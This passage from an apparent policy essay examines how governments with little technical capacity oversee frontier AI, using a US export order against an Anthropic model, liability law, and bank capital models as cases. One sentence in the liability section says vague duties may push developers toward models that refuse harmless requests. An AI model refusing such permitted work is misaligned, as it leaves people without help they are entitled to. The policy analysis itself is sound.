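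A simpler explanation for the form of the ban is that export control was the quickest legal tool available. No federal law lets an agency recall an unsafe AI model, and the June executive order had disclaimed any power to license one. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without legislation the government can act only by stretching existing law case by case. Export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, by private letter. It also sorts people by nationality, so an order based on it would have that flaw however well officials understood the model.

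Even export controls fitted badly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal basis plausible but noted that the government had never before used them to restrict access to an AI model. Export law has traditionally not covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend it to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic had "released" any technology, because a user who sends a question and reads the reply never receives the model itself. The article finds that the alternatives fit no better, since the sanctions laws exempt informational materials and the rules on communications technology were written for imports.

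The lack of legal authority explains the focus on foreigners, but not the 90-minute deadline or the choice of one company.

Those two features have led critics to suspect a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) argues that if hacking ability justified the restrictions, the government should have sent similar letters to other developers.

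The administration denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side denies that it refused. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks later, the government also restrained GPT-5.6, whose maker was on much better terms with the White House, but it made a request rather than issuing an order as it had to Anthropic.

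Officials also had a concern that had little to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos beyond the list of organisations that the government had approved, and officials suspected one addition, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was urging emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who gave suspected access by a China-linked group as part of the reason for the limits. People close to Anthropic say that it cut off the telecoms company promptly when asked. If this concern weighed heavily, a rule about foreigners was less arbitrary than it looked, and Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to act more than a reason.

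The June order therefore only partly supports the capacity argument. Officials had no quick way to measure severity, which probably made a hasty decision more likely and left them unable to answer Anthropic's objections in public. The available law determined the kind of ban. Distrust between the company and the government, whether or not it amounted to retaliation, best explains why a problem later fixed with a software update first led to a shutdown.

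The order also caused problems abroad. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called it another wake-up call for Europe, and Kerry argues that treating allies like adversaries will push them to build their own systems. If officials had measured the danger more precisely, they would have had less reason to cut off friendly governments.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Large developers had read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that developers of open-source models had mostly been left out, and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the text published.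 The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends the executive order as a way to improve security without slowing companies down. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that early access could help agencies find a model's weaknesses and ways it could be misused before it reaches the public. There is also a decent argument for keeping the benchmarks classified, since developers could train their models to do well on published tests and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA.

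The case for secrecy is much weaker for the review procedure than for the test questions, because a company can know how long a review lasts, who decides and how to appeal without learning any of the questions.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money, so it is unclear who will pay for the technical work.

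Some critics doubt that the system is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export order against Anthropic became an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank concedes that restricting the models may have been legitimate, but objects to a president exercising such a power in secret and without a law from Congress. Kessler came close to confirming the threat when he told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

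Such a threat can give a government access it has no legal power to demand, but it works best on companies with a lot to lose in the American market. A foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has much less reason to submit to a review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA, which sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider is in a position to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the evaluations. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because a company refused early access to a model cannot currently tell why.

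## Broad liability in place of inspection

A government that cannot inspect a product but does not want to ban it can let firms sell it and make them pay for any harm it causes. Firms, rather than inspectors, then have to judge the danger beforehand, and a court gets involved only if someone is hurt and sues.

How much the court needs to know depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the court mainly has to establish the cause and extent of the harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so the court must also decide which precautions a reasonable firm would have taken. Under an open statutory standard, legislators forbid conduct in general terms, such as "unfair" practices, and leave an agency and the courts to decide case by case what those terms cover.

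Strict liability makes firms pay for the most harm but requires the least technical judgement from the state. Negligence requires nearly as much judgement as an inspection would, but the state makes that judgement later and about a single accident.

### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

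Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $25 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, a firm that expects to pay in full will buy it, because its expected cost is $15 million with the precaution and $25 million without it. The government doesn't need to know any of these numbers. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing for an accident, so its only cost is the $10 million.

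| Firm's position | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it, strict liability | Expected cost with it, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | $25m | $15m | $10m |
| Has assets of only $220m | $11m | $12.2m | $10m |
| Victims trace the harm to it one time in three | $8.3m | $11.7m | $10m |

A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause skips the precaution under strict liability but takes it under negligence, provided the court can recognise the right precaution. If victims usually cannot trace the harm to the firm, it skips the precaution under both rules.

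Developers usually know more than officials about how their AI models behave, and the gap is wider when government lacks technical capacity. This favours liability over inspection. An intelligence agency, though, may know more than a developer about what foreign hackers are attempting. When nobody understands a risk, liability gives the developer a reason to study it, but only if the developer expects to pay damages.

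No developer could pay in full for the worst harms. If a company worth $100 billion contributed to a $2 trillion disaster, it could pay at most a twentieth of the damage. It would also have no financial reason to be more careful about that disaster than about one costing $100 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Small developers face the same limits with much smaller accidents.

Many AI harms are also hard to trace to one system. The victim of a hacked account rarely learns whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Anthropic found that eight other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so a victim of that exploit would have struggled to show whose model was responsible. Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue, as when a slightly biased system costs each of a million people a few dollars.

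The cost of running a liability or inspection system depends on what the government is trying to control. Courts deal only with cases that go wrong, which saves a lot of work when millions of businesses use AI in mostly harmless ways. But lawsuits are expensive, and only a few companies build frontier models, so inspecting those models before release could cost less.

Shavell's conditions therefore favour liability for ordinary accidents that victims can trace and firms can afford, and regulation for catastrophes. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), considers a regulator who knows too little about the risk and firms that may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. It finds that either system could turn out better than the other, but that using both is generally best. A government that relies on liability because it has no engineers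 no longer needs to assess the risk itself, but firms may still escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

### The FTC and "reasonable" data security

Since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought cases over poor data security under a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices that Congress passed in 1938. Congress deliberately left such terms open. In 1914, a Senate committee reasoned that if it wrote 20 unfair practices into the law, businesses could invent others. Since 1994, a practice has been legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. By August 2015, the FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), and most such cases ended in settlements.

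Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking card details from more than 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text and failed to use firewalls. One hotel's system, made by a company called Micros, accepted "micros" as both the username and the password. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power over cybersecurity and had never given firms fair notice of what the law required.

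The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015), by the law firm Orrick, explains that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fail the law's comparison of costs and benefits, not to "ascertainable certainty" about specific practices. The judges conceded that this test was "far from precise", as Paul Hastings' *Caveat Vendor* notes. But they thought it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second attack that a court might find against it, according to an analysis on JD Supra. They added that the FTC's guidebook and earlier complaints could help firms work out what to do.

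An open standard works fairly well for failings this basic, because a judge can see that "micros" is a weak password without an engineer's help. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and Wyndham settled with the FTC later that year.

The standard was harder to apply to LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. Somebody had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

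The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that LabMD's security caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners overturned that ruling in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, and to have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

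In 2018, another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but held that the order was unenforceable. They imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's programme lacked some measure, x. The FTC's expert testifies that every reasonable programme includes x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC may come back for y and then z, until the court is running the company. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, notes that the court avoided contradicting the Wyndham decision by not deciding whether LabMD's conduct was unfair.

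After these rulings, the FTC could still pursue a firm for unreasonable security, but it could not count on courts to enforce an order that only required the firm to be reasonable in future. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrow order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. To write an order like that, an agency has to know which precaution matters. An open standard had let the FTC put off that technical question, but the agency had to answer it once it wanted to prevent the next breach.

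The case is weaker evidence that the FTC wrote a vague order because it lacked expertise. The FTC's complaint had already listed specific security measures that LabMD lacked, and after the ruling the agency began adding specific safeguards, such as encryption and access controls, to its orders. The court's history of the agency suggests a political reason for caution. In 1978 the FTC tried to ban all advertising aimed at children as unfair. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which closed it for several days, and by barring it from using its power over unfairness to restrict such advertising. That experience gave the FTC good reason to proceed case by case instead of writing detailed rules.

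The LabMD case also took a long time. The court ruled ten years after Tiversa downloaded the file, and by then LabMD had gone out of business.

### Refunds for fraud victims in Britain

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money from their own account. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The Payment Systems Regulator does not tell firms how to detect scams. Even a firm with excellent controls must pay, so the rule is close to strict liability.

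Many large banks had already offered refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, while most other firms together refunded 17%. Firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the new rule with 2023. The value of scams was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, but this excludes losses that the rule does not cover, such as those from international payments.

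The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. Their best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by no more than 23%. The incentive should produce this pattern, but firms with unusually bad records often improve anyway, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Interviews support the evaluators' reading, since many firms said the rule had caused or sped up their investment in fraud controls.

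The evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so it cannot measure the effect on investment scams, which may take 18 months to come to light. The trade body UK Finance reported more claims in 2025, but it counts claims when firms close them, so its figures include many scams from before the rule.

Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Personal losses to international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. There was little sign that customers became careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and 24% of consumers in a survey knew the policy existed.

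Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If we add £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtract the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still considers the policy beneficial, because fraud would probably have grown without it. That is plausible, but on the measured figures alone the policy may only have broken even. The regulator planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

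The refund rule meets Shavell's conditions for liability unusually well. Payment firms have the transaction data, most can afford the refunds, and every payment leaves a record of both accounts. The system costs little to run because firms settle 82% of claims within five business days, mostly without going to court. The rule also specifies who pays, how much and when, so it is hard to call blunt.

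The rule does, however, make payment firms pay for frauds that often begin elsewhere. Online platforms are the source of about 69% of cases and 30% of losses, but they owe victims nothing under it. AI liability could work similarly if people sue the business they dealt with, because it is the one they can identify, even when the company that built the underlying model was better placed to prevent the harm.

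### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) brings software, including AI, under strict product liability. It covers products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The manufacturer is liable even if it was careful, but the injured person first has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, so the court still faces a technical question.

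Much of the directive deals with how hard that question is to answer. Suppose a patient believes that bad medical advice from an AI tool injured her. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the records in a form that she and the judge can understand.

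If the developer fails to disclose the records, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect or its link to the injury, she only needs to show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

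The directive thus puts more of the burden of uncertainty on the party that holds the records. This helps a court with no experts of its own, but a developer who cannot explain its model may have to pay for an injury the model did not cause.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because the science of testing is immature. But it depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the developer knew. If a government laboratory publishes a test that reveals a type of defect, developers will find it much harder to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Official findings that a product broke safety rules would also help claimants. Public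 technical capacity is therefore an alternative to liability and also makes liability work better.

Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim for the cost of a breach, nor could someone claim for being refused a loan by a biased system. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

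The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence laws. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of political agreement. The EU had few people who could test AI models at the time, which suggests that missing capacity does not reliably push governments towards liability.

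### Proposals in the United States

American liability for AI rests mostly on state law, and recent bills in Congress would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, if the developers publish technical information about those tools. This disclosure could give officials and customers information that they lack the capacity to obtain themselves.

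A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for certain injuries that AI models cause to people who were not using them. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Other proposals would give developers a legal defence if a private auditor had certified them.

### Does liability suit uncertainty?

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest case for relying on liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw liability as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil argues that liability should be central because it directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. A developer that expects to pay for those risks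 has a reason to reduce them, whether or not an official has identified them.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil finds two faults in current American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award only limited punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. He would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as courts already do to unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, a court would not need to decide what careful AI development looks like.

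No one could pay for the largest disasters, so Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk while they still can, through punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage, and the same failing had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster was $100 million, so the court would add $100 million to the $10 million in compensation.

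The right addition is hard to set because it depends on the one-in-10,000 estimate. If the true chance was one in a million, the addition should be $1 million. A judge would have to choose between these figures using the kind of risk estimate that governments and developers currently struggle to make. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the sum in this example is ten times the compensation.

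Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would therefore increase punitive damages most for accidents whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely. That is sensible, but it requires even more technical knowledge from the court. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he spoke in 2026, he also supports compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have a reason to examine models, although somebody would still have to measure the capabilities.

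Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that laws excusing firms from liability if they follow approved practices are a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or which safeguards reliably work. If an official checklist turns out to be inadequate, a firm that followed it has no financial reason to do more. Liability for outcomes keeps that reason in place, which is an advantage over a rule written by an ill-informed agency.

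Critics reply that courts lack technical capacity too. LabMD's hypothetical judge, unable to choose between two equally qualified experts, illustrates the problem. Courts do have some advantages over a regulator who must assess a model before release, because they ask a narrower question about one injury and can compel both sides to produce evidence. But these advantages help only after the harm has happened, so they do little against an irreversible disaster. The criticism is also stronger against negligence than against strict liability, since a court applying strict liability need not decide how a careful developer would have behaved.

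Another objection is that vague duties make developers more cautious without making their products safer. A developer that doesn't know what a judge will consider reasonable may invest in things that look careful in court, such as long warnings, extensive paperwork and a model that refuses harmless requests. The British refund rule suggests that clear liability for outcomes can work better. Payment firms responded by improving their fraud controls, and Frontier Economics found limited evidence that the extra checks on payments did material harm. Some firms did worry that the industry would reduce its liability by dropping higher-risk customers, which would hurt honest people.

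Strict liability has its own drawback even when it is clear. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it could make insuring against injury far more expensive and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. If developers pass on their insurance costs, customers pay more for AI products, including those that prevent more injuries than they cause.

### When liability is blunt

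In theory, liability is less blunt than most rules because what a firm pays depends on the harm it does. The developer of a safe model can expect to pay little and the developer of a dangerous one a lot, without the government having to tell them apart beforehand. Liability becomes blunt if victims cannot trace the harm or the developer has no money, because the dangerous developer then pays as little as the safe one. And if a court cannot tell careful development from careless development, it will treat the two alike under a negligence rule.

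For frequent, moderate and traceable harms, such as bad advice from a medical tool, strict liability is often the better choice even for a government with good engineers, because the developer has the test records, sees the complaints and can change the product sooner than an agency can change a rule. But when the harm would be a catastrophe that no firm could pay for, somebody has to find the danger before release. Liability and insurance can give developers more reason to look, but an official who has neither engineers nor access will not know whether they looked hard enough.

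None of these cases shows convincingly that missing capacity leads governments to adopt broad liability. Congress left "unfair" undefined because businesses keep inventing new practices, and Britain's regulator was already collecting detailed fraud data from the largest banks when it made refunds mandatory. The EU had held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985 and was extending that regime to software. Missing capacity matters more afterwards, when an agency has to write an order that a court can enforce or a judge has to decide whether a model was defective.

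## Letting banks measure their own risk

Bank capital rules, like liability, let firms judge their own risks, but under capital rules officials check the firms' measurements before anything goes wrong. Since 2007, large banks in many countries have used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. This arrangement is one of the longest-lasting examples of outsourced oversight. It is also a hard case for the capacity argument, because bank supervisors have far more staff, access and legal power than any government has for overseeing AI developers.

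### Capital and the Basel II models

A bank's capital is shareholders' money that the bank never has to repay. Suppose a bank has lent out 100, using 8 of capital and 92 from depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the loss. If they fail to repay 12, the capital is gone and a deposit insurer or the taxpayer usually covers the remaining 4. Banks that expect such help have a reason to operate with too little capital, so governments set a minimum.

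The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, made its first capital agreement, Basel I, in 1988. The agreement sorted assets into a few categories with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight, added up the results and needed capital of at least 8% of the total. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a sound company as to a shaky one that paid more interest. Critics soon pointed out that this rewarded banks for lending to the shaky one.

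Basel II, which the committee agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this. Smaller banks mostly kept the fixed weights. A large bank could instead estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula in the rules turned that estimate into a risk weight. In an advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

A bank with a loan book of 100 and a risk weight of 100% needs 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital. If its own model produces an average weight of 40%, it needs 100 × 40% × 8% = 3.2, so the same capital can support two and a half times as much lending. The bank was previously holding more capital than its loans warranted if the model is right, but if the model is wrong and the loans lose 5, the loss exceeds the 3.2 of capital and the bank fails.

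Supervisors checked the models behind these figures. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the process in Germany, where a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would examine it. They withheld approval until they were satisfied, and afterwards the bank had to validate the model every year. If loan officers overrode the model's estimates too often, the supervisor could ask for a new model. On paper, these requirements are much stricter than any that developers of frontier AI models face.

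### The same assets in different models

Regulators can check banks' models without building their own by giving several banks the same assets and comparing their answers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) did this for trading risk, comparing the results 15 international banks got when they ran the same invented portfolios through their models. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) did the same for loans, comparing 32 major banks' risk estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies.

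The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. Their disagreement could move an outlying bank's reported capital ratio as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. With 10 units of capital, a 12% ratio implies risk-weighted assets of about 83 and an 8% ratio implies 125, so the most cautious bank would count 50% more risk than the most optimistic one for the same assets.

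Most banks fell within a narrower range, and differences in what banks owned explained most of the overall variation in risk weights. The exercise also could not establish which banks were right, because the borrowers hardly ever defaulted. Estimates varied most for governments, where there is the least experience of default. AI evaluators likewise have to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse from very few cases.

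### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig used the German central bank's register of large loans, which covered 1,603 banks, to compare banks' risk estimates with actual defaults. Only 45 of the banks had applied to use their own models, but those banks made about half the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own risk estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some loans but not for others. A company could borrow from two banks and have its estimated risk affect capital at only one of them. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, yet for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital.

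The banks seem to have known that their low estimates understated the risk. They charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, and those loans went on to lose at least as much money as the others. Estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain from low ones. Behn and colleagues concede that part of the bias could be unintentional, because the bank with the most optimistic view of a company is the most likely to win its business. That would fill the register with optimistic estimates, but it does not explain the higher interest rates.

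The researchers also sorted the modelled loans into four equal groups by estimated risk. In the safest group, banks had estimated that 0.06% of borrowers would default in a year, but 0.53% did. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, but would have needed €6.10 based on actual defaults. Across all four groups, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

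Some of the gap in the safest group comes from the sorting itself, because a group chosen for its low estimates will include many that are too low by chance. But the same effect would make the estimates in the riskiest group too high, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too.

### Why supervisors missed it

The German supervisors were short of staff and, Behn and colleagues report, had to check hundreds of models at once. They could not examine them all in time, which delayed approvals. But a larger staff would still have faced a statistical problem. The median estimate in the sample was a 0.38% chance of default. If that was 22% too low, the true figure was about 0.49%. A bank with 1,000 such borrowers would expect 3.8 defaults a year if the estimate was right and 4.9 if it was too low, a difference too small to detect from one year's results.

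An examiner would need about 12,500 borrower-years of data, or more than 12 years of that bank's records, for the gap to be twice the normal random variation. Recessions make companies default together, so the real wait would be longer. The researchers could see the pattern because they had nearly 238,000 observations of modelled loans from all the banks. Supervisors assessed the models one at a time and did not observe the interest rates, which the researchers had to reconstruct from repayment records and company accounts.

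Banks understated risk mainly on newly issued loans, for which supervisors had no earlier estimate to compare. When existing loans moved to the new system, their risk estimates barely changed, and a sudden fall would have attracted attention.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the cost of finding a breach stayed high even for a regulator with experts and legal access. Better use of the data would have reduced that cost more than another team of examiners checking models one at a time. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out another possibility they mention, that the banks had captured their supervisors. Large banks benefited from the change, expanding their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the fixed weights.

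### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A small London team in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions so large that other traders called one team member the "London Whale".

The bank capped the office's value at risk, the loss it expected the office to exceed on only one trading day in 20. The office broke that limit in January 2012. Later that month the bank adopted a new model, which cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate investigation. The office was back under its limit without having sold anything, and its traders kept adding to their positions.

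JPMorgan's own investigators later found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured movement in prices. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model, but in May the bank went back to the old one.

The bank would have seen the danger sooner with the old model, but that model would not have predicted the loss, which was 47 times its January figure. Value at risk covers a single day and does not measure how bad the worst days will be.

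This happened at one of the most closely supervised banks in the world. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan. Senate investigators found that the bank had disclosed the broken limit and the new model that would lower the figure in its routine reports to the OCC, and that examiners did not follow up on either. The bank had also left out information about the portfolio. The examiners had the skills and authority to ask why measured risk had halved in a few days, and anyone who asked for the spreadsheet might have found the mistake.

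### Two simple limits

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators kept the models but limited how much a bank could gain from them. Basel III, agreed in 2010, introduced an international leverage ratio, which requires a bank to have capital of at least 3% of everything it owns or has lent, whatever the risk. In 2017 the Basel Committee added the output floor. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, explains that the floor stops a bank's modelled requirement from falling below 72.5% of what it would be under the regulators' standard weights.

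The table applies both limits to the loan book of 100, assuming a standard weight of 100%. It simplifies the rules, which apply to a whole bank and count slightly different kinds of capital.

| Average risk weight in the bank's model | Capital under the model alone | With the leverage ratio | With the leverage ratio and output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
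| 40% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The floor takes away any reward for pushing the modelled weight below 72.5% of the standard weight, but a bank with a modelled weight at 80% of the standard still benefits from its model. The leverage ratio matters most for assets with very low standard weights. The usual standard weight for a bank's own government's bonds is zero, so the floor is also zero and the bank needs no capital for them under the risk-weight rules. The leverage ratio still requires capital equal to 3% of their value.

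Both limits are blunt. If 40% is the right weight for the loan book, the floor makes the bank hold another 2.6 of capital for no gain in safety. Once the floor applies, the bank again needs the same capital for a sound company as for a shaky one in the same standard category, which was the complaint about Basel I. The leverage ratio is blunter still, since it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a start-up. In November 2025 American regulators relaxed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly because it discouraged them from dealing in government bonds.

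The figure of 72.5% was also a compromise. European governments, whose banks relied heavily on models, wanted a lower floor than the Americans did.

### Adoption by late 2026

The output floor was due to start in 2022, but the committee delayed it by a year because of the pandemic and allowed five years to phase it in. The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. The EU is raising its floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. KPMG reports that Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply them from 1 January 2027, with the full floor in place by 2030.

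The United States is the main exception. In March 2026 its three banking regulators replaced a controversial 2023 proposal with a new one (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new proposal set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's board was due to vote on final rules on 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

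Despite the delay, a 2010 law already stops the largest American banks from using their models to lower their capital requirement below the one set by the American standard weights, which amounts to a floor of 100%. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* lists the output floor among the main differences between the new American package and the rules elsewhere.

When one country delays, others also have a reason to wait. Britain postponed its start by a year, partly to see what Washington would do, and the EU has put off its new rules on trading risk. Eurofi's *Global and EU implementation of Basel III* reports that European banks object to being treated more strictly than their American competitors, and that full implementation could raise requirements by 10% to 15% for some of them. These delays come from competition between countries and have little to do with how well anyone can inspect a model.

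### The case for a backstop

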